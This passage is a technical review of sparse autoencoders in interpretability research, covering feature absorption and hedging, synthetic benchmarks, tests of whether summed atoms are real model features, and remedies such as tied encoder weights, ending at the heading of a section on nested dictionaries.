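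The merge criterion could miss some cases of absorption. With strengths between 1 and 2, a parent can be half as strong as its child, so the edge of the data cone nearest the child is $v_c + \tfrac12 v_p$. If the parent and child are perpendicular, this edge has a cosine of 0.894 with the child, just below the limit of 0.9. If the parent and child have a cosine above about 0.06, the edge's cosine with the child exceeds the limit, and an atom there does not count as a merge. About a third of random pairs in 64 dimensions are that close. But this cannot explain why 3,500 SAEs had no merges, because absorption in the other two thirds of pairs would still count.

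The results do not show that training avoids the sums that theory predicts, because the SAEs failed to recover most features even in the easiest case, where no pairs were nested. The share of nested pairs hardly affected the results. The best settings gave 4.6% of features an atom with no nesting and 4.5% with every pair nested. Nesting also makes each child 32 times rarer, from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the experiment could not separate the effect of dependence from the effect of rarity.

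### Why an optimum that merges is not enough

The MAIS agenda includes a proof that absorption is optimal for one parent and one child, but Plascencia's SAEs differ from the proof's setting in several ways. The proof assumes the best possible code for each activation, while an SAE computes its code in one pass. The proof also covers two features instead of Plascencia's 256, and it applies to the whole population rather than a finite sample. Finally, it doesn't establish which dictionary gradient descent reaches from a random start.

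The best dictionary for 256 overlapping features and a one-pass encoder might contain no clean pairs, so the absence of merges does not show that training failed to minimize its loss. But the encoder's limits are probably not the whole explanation. In other synthetic experiments, exact sparse coding with an SAE's learned atoms did not close the gap, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

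The four-feature experiment in *A is for Absorption* was much easier, since it had no superposition and averaged fewer than one active feature per input. Its SAE recovered every feature when there was no nesting, so nesting caused the sum that the SAE learned in the nested case. The two experiments show that trained SAEs can reach a merged optimum in an easy problem, but may learn neither the features nor the sums in a harder one.

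### Mixing without a sparsity penalty

SAEs can also mix features when the dictionary has too few latents, for a reason unrelated to sparsity. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the reconstruction error is lower when that latent's atom includes some of the other feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025).

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and one latent. Feature 1 is the more common one and gets the latent. Suppose for simplicity that the latent is on exactly when feature 1 fires, and that all strengths are 1. The decoder also has a bias $b$, a vector that it adds to every reconstruction. To minimise the squared error, the bias must equal the average activation when the latent is off, and the atom must make up the difference when it is on:

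$$b = P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\,v_2, \qquad w \propto v_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,v_2.$$

Here $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 2 fires when feature 1 does. The atom includes feature 2 in proportion to how much more often it fires with feature 1 than without it. This short calculation gives the right sign in all four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested:

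| Relation between the features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Predicted share of $v_2$ | Trained atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | $v_1$ alone |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | $v_1$ plus some $v_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $v_1$ plus some $v_2$, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | $v_1$ minus some $v_2$ |

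In the parent-and-child case, the trained atom's component along $v_2$ was about a quarter of its component along $v_1$, which is a tilt of about 14°. This is close to the 13° that an earlier section gave for the best single atom at the same rates. The ratio is slightly higher than the formula predicts because a real latent also fires more strongly when both features are present.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. A latent that includes some of $v_2$ responds when feature 2 fires alone, and this adds to the penalty. A child feature never fires alone, so including it doesn't add to the penalty in this way. With negative correlation, the latent responds less to feature 2, so the mixing doesn't add to the penalty either.

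When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both of the correlated features exactly, even with a weak penalty, which shows that the missing latent caused the mixing. The result also fits the earlier argument that a pair of correlated features can be stable if each sometimes fires alone. For a parent and child, however, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

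A hedged atom is not a spurious extreme point. For a parent and child with one latent and no bias, the best atom makes an angle $\theta$ with the parent, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{P(\text{parent}) - P(\text{child})}.$$

If the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, the atom is 17° from the parent's direction, $v_1$. If these rates are reversed, it is 40° away. The sum is at 45°, so in both cases the atom lies inside the data cone, whose edges are $v_1$ and the sum. A penalty of 0.1 barely moved the minimum in the loss curves that Chanin and colleagues calculated for these rates. With negative correlation, the atom is $v_1$ minus a positive multiple of $v_2$, which is outside the cone.

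Hedging probably affects most SAEs for language models, since even very wide ones seem to miss features. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on the small language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then added 64 latents and continued training. An old atom that had included a feature should lose that component once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old atoms moved within the span of the new atoms, and subtracted their movement within the span of 64 random directions. They also continued training a copy without new latents to control for the effect of extra training.

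On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs grew but did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. In one example, the new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old atom that lost most of the new direction belonged to a latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which these links use.

This is good evidence that the atoms of narrow SAEs contain parts of missing features, but the measured amount may be too high. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new atoms and the movement of the old ones probably tend to align with those directions. Random directions do not, so subtracting the result for random directions removes too little. The measurement also does not show where an atom lies relative to the edges of the data.

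### A larger benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data that look more like a language model's activations. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, each parent has four children, and no two children of the same parent fire together. The remaining dependence between features comes from random correlations. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than features they are meant to find.

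The benchmark scores each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its atom. The score, F1, combines the fraction of the latent's firings that are correct with the fraction of the feature's firings that it detects, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best architecture reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The features are therefore easy to read from the activations, and the autoencoders score lower because they have to find the features without labels.

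Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied one property at a time. Stronger correlations improved the reconstructions but slightly reduced F1. This would be expected from hedging, because mixing correlated features into one latent lowers the error but makes the latent a worse detector. Varying the depth of the hierarchy barely changed the ranking of the architectures. More variable firing strengths brought the atoms closer to the true directions, which is consistent with the earlier geometry, where varied strengths move the edges of the data cone towards the features. They also reduced F1, because weak firings are hard to tell from the overlap of other features.

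The benchmark measures how well latents match single features and does not count atoms that are sums. The fall in F1 is therefore consistent with mixing but does not show that mixing occurred, let alone that the mixtures lie at extreme points. Correlation also had a small effect compared with the gap between the best SAE and the labelled classifiers.

### When poor recovery has another cause

A low recovery rate alone isn't evidence that an SAE has merged features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity. In their more realistic setting, where some features are thousands of times rarer than others, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but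 TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

These features fire independently, so co-occurrence cannot have caused the low recovery. The SAEs almost always found the most common features and missed the rare ones. Given the range of frequencies in the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, so an SAE could explain more than half the variance by recovering only these.

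That explanation does not work for the simpler setting, in which every feature was equally common. Three of the four kinds of SAE still explained about two thirds of the variance, and one of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the same kind of data, so the features were recoverable, and how many an SAE recovered depended on how it enforced sparsity. The BatchTopK result resembles the diffuse phase in Plascencia's experiment, in which SAEs reconstruct activations well from atoms that match very few source features.

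Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on language models with baseline SAEs whose atoms or encoder directions were partly or wholly random. The baselines scored about as well as the ordinary SAEs on how easily people or models could interpret their latents (0.87 versus 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing specific facts (0.73 versus 0.72). One baseline let each atom move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such an atom can still learn, because it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Even so, the comparison shows that a plausible interpretation and good test scores are weak evidence that an atom points along one feature, or along a particular sum.

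### The missing S in "short"

Nobody has a list of a language model's source features, so researchers look for concepts whose labels they can check. *A is for Absorption* used the first letter of a word. "Starts with S" applies to words regardless of their meaning, so it is a natural parent, and individual words such as "short" are its children.

The researchers used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on one direction in the activations, and found the latent that best detected the same letter. For S, this was the latent that does not activate on "short". The probe classified "short" correctly, so the activation contained the information that the latent failed to detect.

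On "short", a different latent was active, specific to that word. Its atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S. To test whether this component mattered, the researchers removed one latent's contribution at a time (ablation) and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Removing the word's own latent had the largest effect on "short".

A cosine of 0.12 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It is nearly six times the typical cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. Real atoms are not random directions, but the ablation is separate evidence that the latent helps the model identify the first letter.

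It is harder to tell whether the atom is at an edge of the data cone. Suppose the probe gives the parent's true direction $p$ and the rest of the atom is the child's direction $c$, so that the atom points along $c + 0.12p$. In the toy model with equal strengths, complete absorption gives $c + p$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. For $c + 0.12p$ to be the full sum, the feature for "short" would have to fire about eight times as strongly as the feature for S. That is possible, since an activation could hold much more information about a word than about its first letter. But an atom that contains only part of the parent's direction could also have a cosine of about 0.12 with the parent. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring how the two components vary over many occurrences of the word.

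The firing pattern is more informative. The word "short" always begins with S, so the hierarchy is strict, and the parent's latent fails to fire exactly where the child's latent supplies the parent's direction. Hedging changes what a latent adds, but would not stop it from firing on one child. In the toy model with the same pattern, the child's atom lies on an extreme ray, so the pattern here is the best evidence from a language model that an SAE has learned a spurious extreme ray. This is still an inference, because the study did not examine the cone itself.

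### Counting absorption

To test many SAEs, *A is for Absorption* turned the example into a metric:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent, and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. On each of these words, ablate the active latents one at a time and find the one with the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter.
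4. Count the word as a case of absorption if that latent's atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 on the scale of the model's raw scores.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Step 1 is needed because an SAE may have separate latents for, say, capital and lower-case S. This splitting is harmless here, since one of the main latents still fires on each word.

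The cosine threshold is low enough that about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would exceed it, so the metric relies mostly on the ablation. The metric is conservative because it requires a clear gap between the two largest effects, which excludes words whose letter information comes from several latents.

The researchers applied the metric to hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the width or sparsity does not remove absorption. The absorption rate tends to be higher in wider SAEs, as expected from theory, because they have more room for latents that respond to individual words.

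The metric misses partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but more weakly than it should. Chanin and colleagues describe how SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, later added a measure for this. The metric also doesn't work in a model's later layers, because attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model will give its answer, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect. Spelling is also only one kind of hierarchy. Each word has exactly one first letter and the labels are free of error, which is rarely true of concepts such as "dog" and "labrador", so the rates for letters may not carry over to concepts that matter more.

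### Atoms that contain other atoms

The first-letter test works only when the parent is already known. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for sums without a known parent. They trained a second, smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the atoms of an existing SAE. If an atom is the sum of several more basic directions, the meta-SAE should be able to rebuild it from a few of its own atoms.

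A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, trained on the atoms of a 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2 small, explained about 55% of the variance in those atoms with about four meta-latents active per atom. Many of the decompositions made sense. For example, the atom of a latent for Albert Einstein split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

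The shared structure is real, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would explain only about 5% of a random atom. Till's argument about wide dictionaries also predicts this structure.

But this kind of decomposition does not prove that the SAE added the features together. Networks in superposition tend to give related features similar directions. A network with a single Einstein feature might therefore place it near the directions for scientists and for Germany, and the meta-SAE would find the same overlap. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its atoms may be mixtures too.

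The fit is also loose, since an atom of length one with 55% of its squared length explained is still about 0.67 away from its reconstruction, whereas Plascencia's criterion for a merge allows 0.05. The shared directions therefore leave a substantial part of the typical atom in the larger SAE unexplained. The result shows that many atoms have components in common, but not that they are exact sums. Because a meta-SAE is trained on the atoms and not on the activations, it also cannot show whether any atom lies at an extreme point of the data.

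## Is a summed direction an error or a real feature of the model?

If a stricter test showed that the Einstein atom is exactly the sum of the directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", we still wouldn't know whether the SAE had made a mistake. One view is that the sum is an error because its parts can occur separately. Another is that the activations do not determine what the parts are. The network may also use the sum as a unit, in which case the SAE has found the right direction.

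### When the parts can occur separately

In synthetic data, it is easy to argue that the sum is an error, because the experimenter knows the features. An SAE with a spare latent may learn one latent for fur alone, one for ears alone and one for the two together. It reconstructs every image well, but its "fur" latent does not activate on cats, which have both, so anyone who uses that latent to find furry things will miss most of them.

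The same complaint applies to real data if the parts can vary separately. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A single variable for animal and background would describe nearly all of them but fail on a cow on a beach. The paper therefore trains autoencoders with an extra penalty. For each pair of latents, it considers all the combinations that would exist if the two varied freely, finds the missing one that is farthest from its nearest occurring combination, and penalises that distance.

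In the cat example, this penalty would favour the separate features. Latents for fur and ears take all four combinations of on and off, so the penalty is zero. If there are instead three latents, for fur alone, ears alone and both together, no two of them ever fire at once. Each of the three pairs then lacks the combination in which both latents are on, which is a distance of 1 from the nearest combination that does occur, so the penalty is 3. In tests on more than 20,000 models, the method improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over existing methods.

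The penalty can't distinguish the true features from the absorbed latents if a child feature never fires without its parent. The true features lack the combination in which only the child fires, and the absorbed latents lack the one in which both latents fire. Both dictionaries therefore get a penalty of 1.

A mixed code can still work on new combinations of features, such as a cow on a beach. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained disentanglement methods on images in which two factors were correlated. The methods did not separate these factors, but the models still generalised to combinations outside the training data.

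### Could another basis produce the same points?

A commenter, Ali Shehper, raised a different objection to the 2024 experiment with two pairs of features in a plane. The experimenters had placed the features along the axes, so they counted diagonal atoms as failures. Shehper replied that the SAE is trained only on the points, and that infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions describe the same plane. On this view, the experimenters' choice of axes is not in the training data, and an SAE that finds four diagonals has succeeded. It also has not lost a feature, unlike the SAE in Till's example.

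This objection is correct for the first dataset, where both features always fired at the same strength. Four features that lie along the diagonals and fire one at a time would produce the same points. This description is also simpler, because the original needs two features whose strengths always match.

Another commenter argued that the diagonals are the privileged directions of both datasets because a code with diagonal atoms has a lower L1 norm. The commenter also gave a weaker reason, that the diagonals are the principal components, the directions of greatest variance. This is not quite right, because the four combinations are equally common, so the variance is the same in every direction.

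One of the experimenters accepted the criticism that the features in the equal-strength data were not the intended ones, so the SAE was not really learning composed features there. The experimenter also agreed with Shehper that a different basis could generate the data, but still considered this a problem for language models. If an SAE learns "the" in three different contexts, it is unclear how anyone would recover a single feature for "the".

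The objection is weaker for the second dataset, where the strengths varied independently, because those activations retain some information about the original axes. They fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes, and a point's coordinates along the axes are independent. Its coordinates along the diagonals are not, since a point at the far end of one diagonal must have a coordinate of zero on the other. The points are compatible both with the assumption that features have independent strengths, which recovers the axes, and with the assumption that the best features have the smallest L1 norm, which selects the diagonals.

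Inputs with only one active feature provide stronger evidence. Take the average activations for cats, fur coats, marble busts and bare walls, and compute

$$r = \bar x_{\text{cat}} - \bar x_{\text{coat}} - \bar x_{\text{bust}} + \bar x_{\text{wall}}.$$

If the layer has only the fur and ears features, then $r = 0$. If a third feature also fires for furry animals, $r$ is that feature's contribution. Three mutually exclusive features could also give $r = 0$, but only if the third matched the sum of the other two in both direction and strength, which is very unlikely in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The comparison also requires the four groups of images to be alike in other respects, such as background and lighting.

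If fur and ears always fire together at equal strength, we can't make such a comparison. Later layers receive one number along one direction, so what they compute on these inputs can't depend on how we divide that direction between fur and ears. Calling the sum a single feature therefore describes the activations correctly.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a perfect description of the activations might not match how the network uses them. The Apollo Research team that warned about composed colour-and-shape features distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the statistical structure of a layer's outputs (for example, by describing them in as few bits as possible), from features of the model, which are the variables that the network's own computations use. To find features of the model, the team suggests drawing a graph with a node for each feature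 and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another, then choosing the features that make the graph simplest.

The structure in a model's activations can differ from the features the model uses, because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the point $(x, y)$ always lies on a complicated curve, but the network processes the numbers as if they were unrelated. An SAE might find many latents for short segments of the curve, although the network never uses the relation between $x$ and $y$.

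For a sum of features, two small networks are enough to show the difference. Both have a layer with the fur and ears activations, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates along $v_1$ and $v_2$. The next layer of one network has two neurons, and the next layer of the other has one:

$$\text{separate: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

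When feature strengths are 0 or 1, the joint neuron responds only when both features are present, so that network uses only their combination. The earlier layer's activations are identical in both networks, and no method that uses only those activations can distinguish the two.

The graph criterion distinguishes the separate features from their sums. With three colours and three shapes, suppose the next layer has one neuron for each colour and each shape. A graph with the six separate features needs six edges, while a graph with the nine sums needs 18, because a red square activates both the "red" and "square" neurons. If the next layer instead has one neuron for each combination, the separate features need 18 edges and the sums need nine.

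One commenter objected that the network uses neither "red square" nor "red" and "square" as its own concepts, so the analyst's task is only to translate. The commenter added that the effect of "red" on later layers can be recovered from the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and that descriptions at different levels may all be useful. The researchers replied that this defence applies equally to raw neurons, which represent the activations without any error. They argued that a decomposition should find the variables that the network uses, and that an analyst who must consult later layers to find them has conceded that the decomposition did not.

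A second commenter noted that someone could see from the activations alone that the space splits into colours and shapes. The researchers agreed, but said the split might not matter to the network. They also accepted that their examples don't prove that work on activations is bound to fail. This seems right, since the examples show only that one layer's activations can be insufficient, not that they usually are. The combinations an SAE finds may still be a good place to start.

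### Does a frequent combination deserve its own code word?

People often give a combination of ideas its own name when it comes up frequently, because the name shortens what they have to say. For example, "breakfast" replaces "the first meal of the day". Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this reasoning to SAEs. They treat the latents as a message from which a receiver rebuilds the activations, and prefer the dictionary with the shortest average message.

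They consider two features, $A$ and $B$, that are either on or off. An ideal code for something that is on with probability $p$ takes, on average,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. Separate latents therefore cost $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$. A dictionary with latents for $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both costs the sum of three such terms. It always has fewer active latents when the features sometimes fire together, but its message is not always shorter.

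If each feature fires on 10% of inputs, the result depends on how often they coincide:

| Joint firing | Separate latents | With a latent for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

A joint latent is neither better nor worse than separate latents when the pair fires together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only 0.16. Moderately related features would therefore get a joint latent, but independent features never would.

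However, the formula encodes each latent separately. A sender who uses the correlation between fur and ears needs only 0.848 bits in the 5% case with either dictionary, since each set of latents determines the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode the latents separately so that people can understand each one by itself. The argument for a joint latent is therefore partly about the reader's convenience. It also concerns features of the activations, in the Apollo Research team's sense, and does not show that the network uses the sum.

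The same principle can also count against large sums. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on handwritten digits, the sparsest ones learned latents that looked like whole digits, while the one with the shortest description length learned pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compromises between a single latent and separate ones by grouping atoms into blocks. One label identifies the whole block, while each atom in it keeps its own strength. Identifying eight active blocks out of 1,000, with two atoms per block, takes about 64 bits, whereas identifying 16 atoms individually out of 2,000 takes about 131. Descriptions in the paper were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. In such a code, fur and ears could share a label without becoming a single direction.

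### Testing the network's sensitivity

We need evidence from outside the layer's activations to find out what the network uses. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) look for it in how language models respond to small disturbances. A network that computes in superposition must suppress the interference between overlapping features while preserving their real signals, so it should be more sensitive to a push along a feature's direction than along a mixture of features. They call this feature-specific error correction.

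Their test changes the residual stream at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measures how far this moves the residual stream at the second-to-last layer. If $a$ is the original activation and $d$ is a unit direction perpendicular to it, the changed activation is

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\|a\|\,d.$$

This turns the activation by an angle $\alpha$ towards $d$ without changing its length. Small angles have almost no effect, which earlier researchers called an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim record the angle at which the effect passes a threshold, using the median over 30 short text prompts. For a pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest effect of the weaker direction.

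They then repeat this for mixtures $d = \cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$ of two perpendicular directions. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone reach the threshold at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they fit the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

At $p = 2$, a mixture needs the same push as the pure directions, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. When $p$ is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. For two equally influential directions, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the push that either direction needs alone, measured by $\sin\alpha$. This is about 5% more at $p = 2.3$ and approaches 41% more as $p$ goes to infinity.

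The main experiment used six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the largest downstream effect. SAE directions are the atoms of 33 of the most active latents in a Gemma Scope SAE. The other three kinds are controls, including average differences between randomly paired prompts.

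| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE atoms | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, threshold, text source and measure of effect. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2. The random differences are the most useful control because they resemble contrastive directions in everything except a shared meaning. The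 MELBO result is weaker evidence because the search selects directions for their sensitivity, and mixtures of them would probably be less sensitive anyway.

To check the method, they applied it to a toy network with known features. The true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the values in language models. The true features of language models might therefore have higher exponents than the candidates in the table. But the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so they don't rely much on its exact exponents.

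Plateaus might also reflect general robustness instead of error correction, or a tendency to pull activations back towards a curved region where they normally lie. An exponent above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### What the test would show about a suspected sum

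The result for SAE atoms does not show that they are single features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the effect of a push as a function of the sum of its components along the features, each raised to the power $p$. Suppose four perpendicular features are equally influential, and an SAE has one atom for $v_1 + v_2$ and another for $v_3 + v_4$. A push of size $a$ along the first atom and $b$ along the second then gives

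$$2\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt2}\right)^p + 2\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)^p = 2^{1 - p/2}\,(a^p + b^p).$$

The exponent is the same as for two single features. The test compares directions with mixtures of those directions, so it cannot detect that each direction was already a mixture.

A test of a suspected sum would have to compare it with its own parts. It should also include their difference, $v_1 - v_2$, because a network without privileged directions may simply be more sensitive to one diagonal than the other. In the same model with $p = 2.3$ and equally influential parts, the pushes relative to those for $v_1$ and $v_2$ would be:

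| Directions that the network privileges | Push along the sum | Push along the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The parts, $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| The sum and the difference | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| None | 1, or above 1 if the difference is below | 1, or above 1 if the sum is below |

If the parts and their sum are all privileged directions in the network, the hardest direction to push along might lie between the sum and one part, so an analyst would need to try several mixtures.

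No one appears to have run this comparison on a suspected sum, and it would be difficult. The expected effect is about 5%, while the measured points typically lie within 2% of the fitted curve. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also excluded the 210 of 528 contrastive pairs with a cosine of 0.1 or more, because making such directions perpendicular distorts them. Features that often fire together tend to have similar directions in superposition, so the pairs most likely to produce misleading sums are also the hardest to test.

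### Separating parts that rarely split

An analyst can also change one part of a sum and leave the other in place. Let $f(x)$ be the output of a later neuron and $x_0$ an activation with neither fur nor ears. Adding the features separately and together gives

$$\Delta = f(x_0 + v_1 + v_2) - f(x_0 + v_1) - f(x_0 + v_2) + f(x_0).$$

$\Delta$ is 0 for the earlier network with separate neurons and 1 for the network with a joint neuron. In a language model, plateaus could make $\Delta$ positive for almost any two directions, since two small pushes may have an effect only together. A measured $\Delta$ therefore needs to be compared with the values for unrelated pairs of features.

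This approach can be used even when the parts always occur together. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so no text can contain the word without the letter. The absorption study removed the whole contribution of the latent for "short". A more specific test would remove only its component along the probe for S. If the model then misspelled the word but still used its meaning correctly, that would be evidence that later layers read the letter separately.

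Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give an example of directions whose effects combine. They asked Gemma-2-9B to continue "The other day I met someone who" while pushing its activations towards poverty, female gender, or both. Pushing towards both produced a story about a homeless woman. They note that such steering does not establish that either direction is a feature of the model.

All these interventions can create activations that the network never encountered in training. If the model behaves strangely when S is removed from "short", the cause may be the unnatural activation. A member of the Apollo Research team also asked how an analyst would know what the model should ideally do after an intervention, and how the test would distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. When the parts sometimes occur separately, real inputs are safer to use. For example, photographs of hairless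 cats are better evidence about ears without fur than an edited activation is.

The network's weights are another source of evidence, because they determine what later layers read. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original and that each read one direction and write one direction. They train the pieces so that only a few should be necessary on any input, and the rest should be removable in any combination without changing the output. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found less feature splitting than with activation-based methods.

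This constraint makes it harder to invent a combination. Suppose a neuron reads only fur. An SAE can divide fur into "fur alone" and "fur with ears", but two weight pieces that each reproduced the neuron's full response on their own inputs would add up to twice the real weight. If the neuron instead reads the sum of fur and ears, a weight piece can read that summed direction. Weights alone don't reveal what a direction means, so the analyst still needs activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore learns weight pieces and activation features together, and describes each piece by the features it reads or writes.

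If the pieces pass these tests, Bushnaq and colleagues consider them strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

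## Which methods recover the separate features?

Most proposed remedies train a dictionary on activations alone and change its encoder, its loss or its size. The parent $p$ and child $c$ from the absorption example are a simple test for all of them. The activations are 0, $p$ and $p + c$, and an ordinary sparsity penalty is lower for the atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ than for the true directions $p$ and $c$, so a remedy has to change the training in a way that favours $c$.

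### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent's encoder direction to differ from its atom. The parent's atom is $p$, but its encoder direction is $p - c$, so the latent stays silent on $p + c$. A tied SAE uses the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^\top (x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = Wz + b.$$

If the parent's atom is $p$ and the bias is zero, the parent's latent must now fire at strength 1 on $p + c$, because $p \cdot (p + c) = 1$. The absorbed dictionary therefore reconstructs $p + c$ incorrectly, as $2p + c$, because its two latents fire at 1 and 1.41. The atoms $p$ and $c$ still reconstruct everything exactly.

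When the four-feature absorption experiment was repeated with tied weights, the SAE recovered all four features. A tied SAE also recovered the directions of ten features represented in nine dimensions, although its reconstructions were no longer exact. The same researchers also gave SAEs eight latents for four independent features. The ordinary SAE used a spare latent for the sum of two features, as Till had predicted, while the tied SAE left its four spare latents unused. A tied latent for the sum of fur and ears would also fire on fur alone, so the SAE could not reserve it for inputs that contain both features.

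However, tied weights do not always favour the true features. The perpendicular atoms $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-c)/\sqrt2$ also reconstruct $p$ and $p + c$ exactly. Their L1 norm is 1.41 on both activations, whereas the true features have a norm of 1 on $p$ and 2 on $p + c$. The false pair therefore has the lower average penalty if the parent fires alone less than 1.41 times as often as it fires with the child. In the toy experiment, the parent fired alone four times as often, so the true features had the lower penalty. Tied weights are also a problem when the true features are not perpendicular. If two features are 60° apart, as in the hexagon of correlated pairs, two perpendicular atoms cannot match both.

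When the researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still found patterns that looked like absorption. Further toy experiments suggested that the cause was a shortage of latents. With 20 features and five latents, a tied SAE learned five clean features as long as all the features were independent. The researchers then took a feature that had no latent and made it fire whenever either of two features with latents fired. The atom for each of those two features now included part of the feature without a latent, and a negative part of the other feature in the pair. All five atoms were still perpendicular, so a penalty on overlapping atoms would not have helped.

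These mixed latents fired strongly on their main feature and weakly when the missing parent appeared without it. The researchers therefore penalized any alignment between an atom and the activations on which its latent fires weakly. This recovered clean atoms in the toy models, but in one case it left the feature that contributed most to the activations without a latent. They could not get the method to work well on language models, perhaps because the strong and weak firings overlap there.

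### Nested dictionaries

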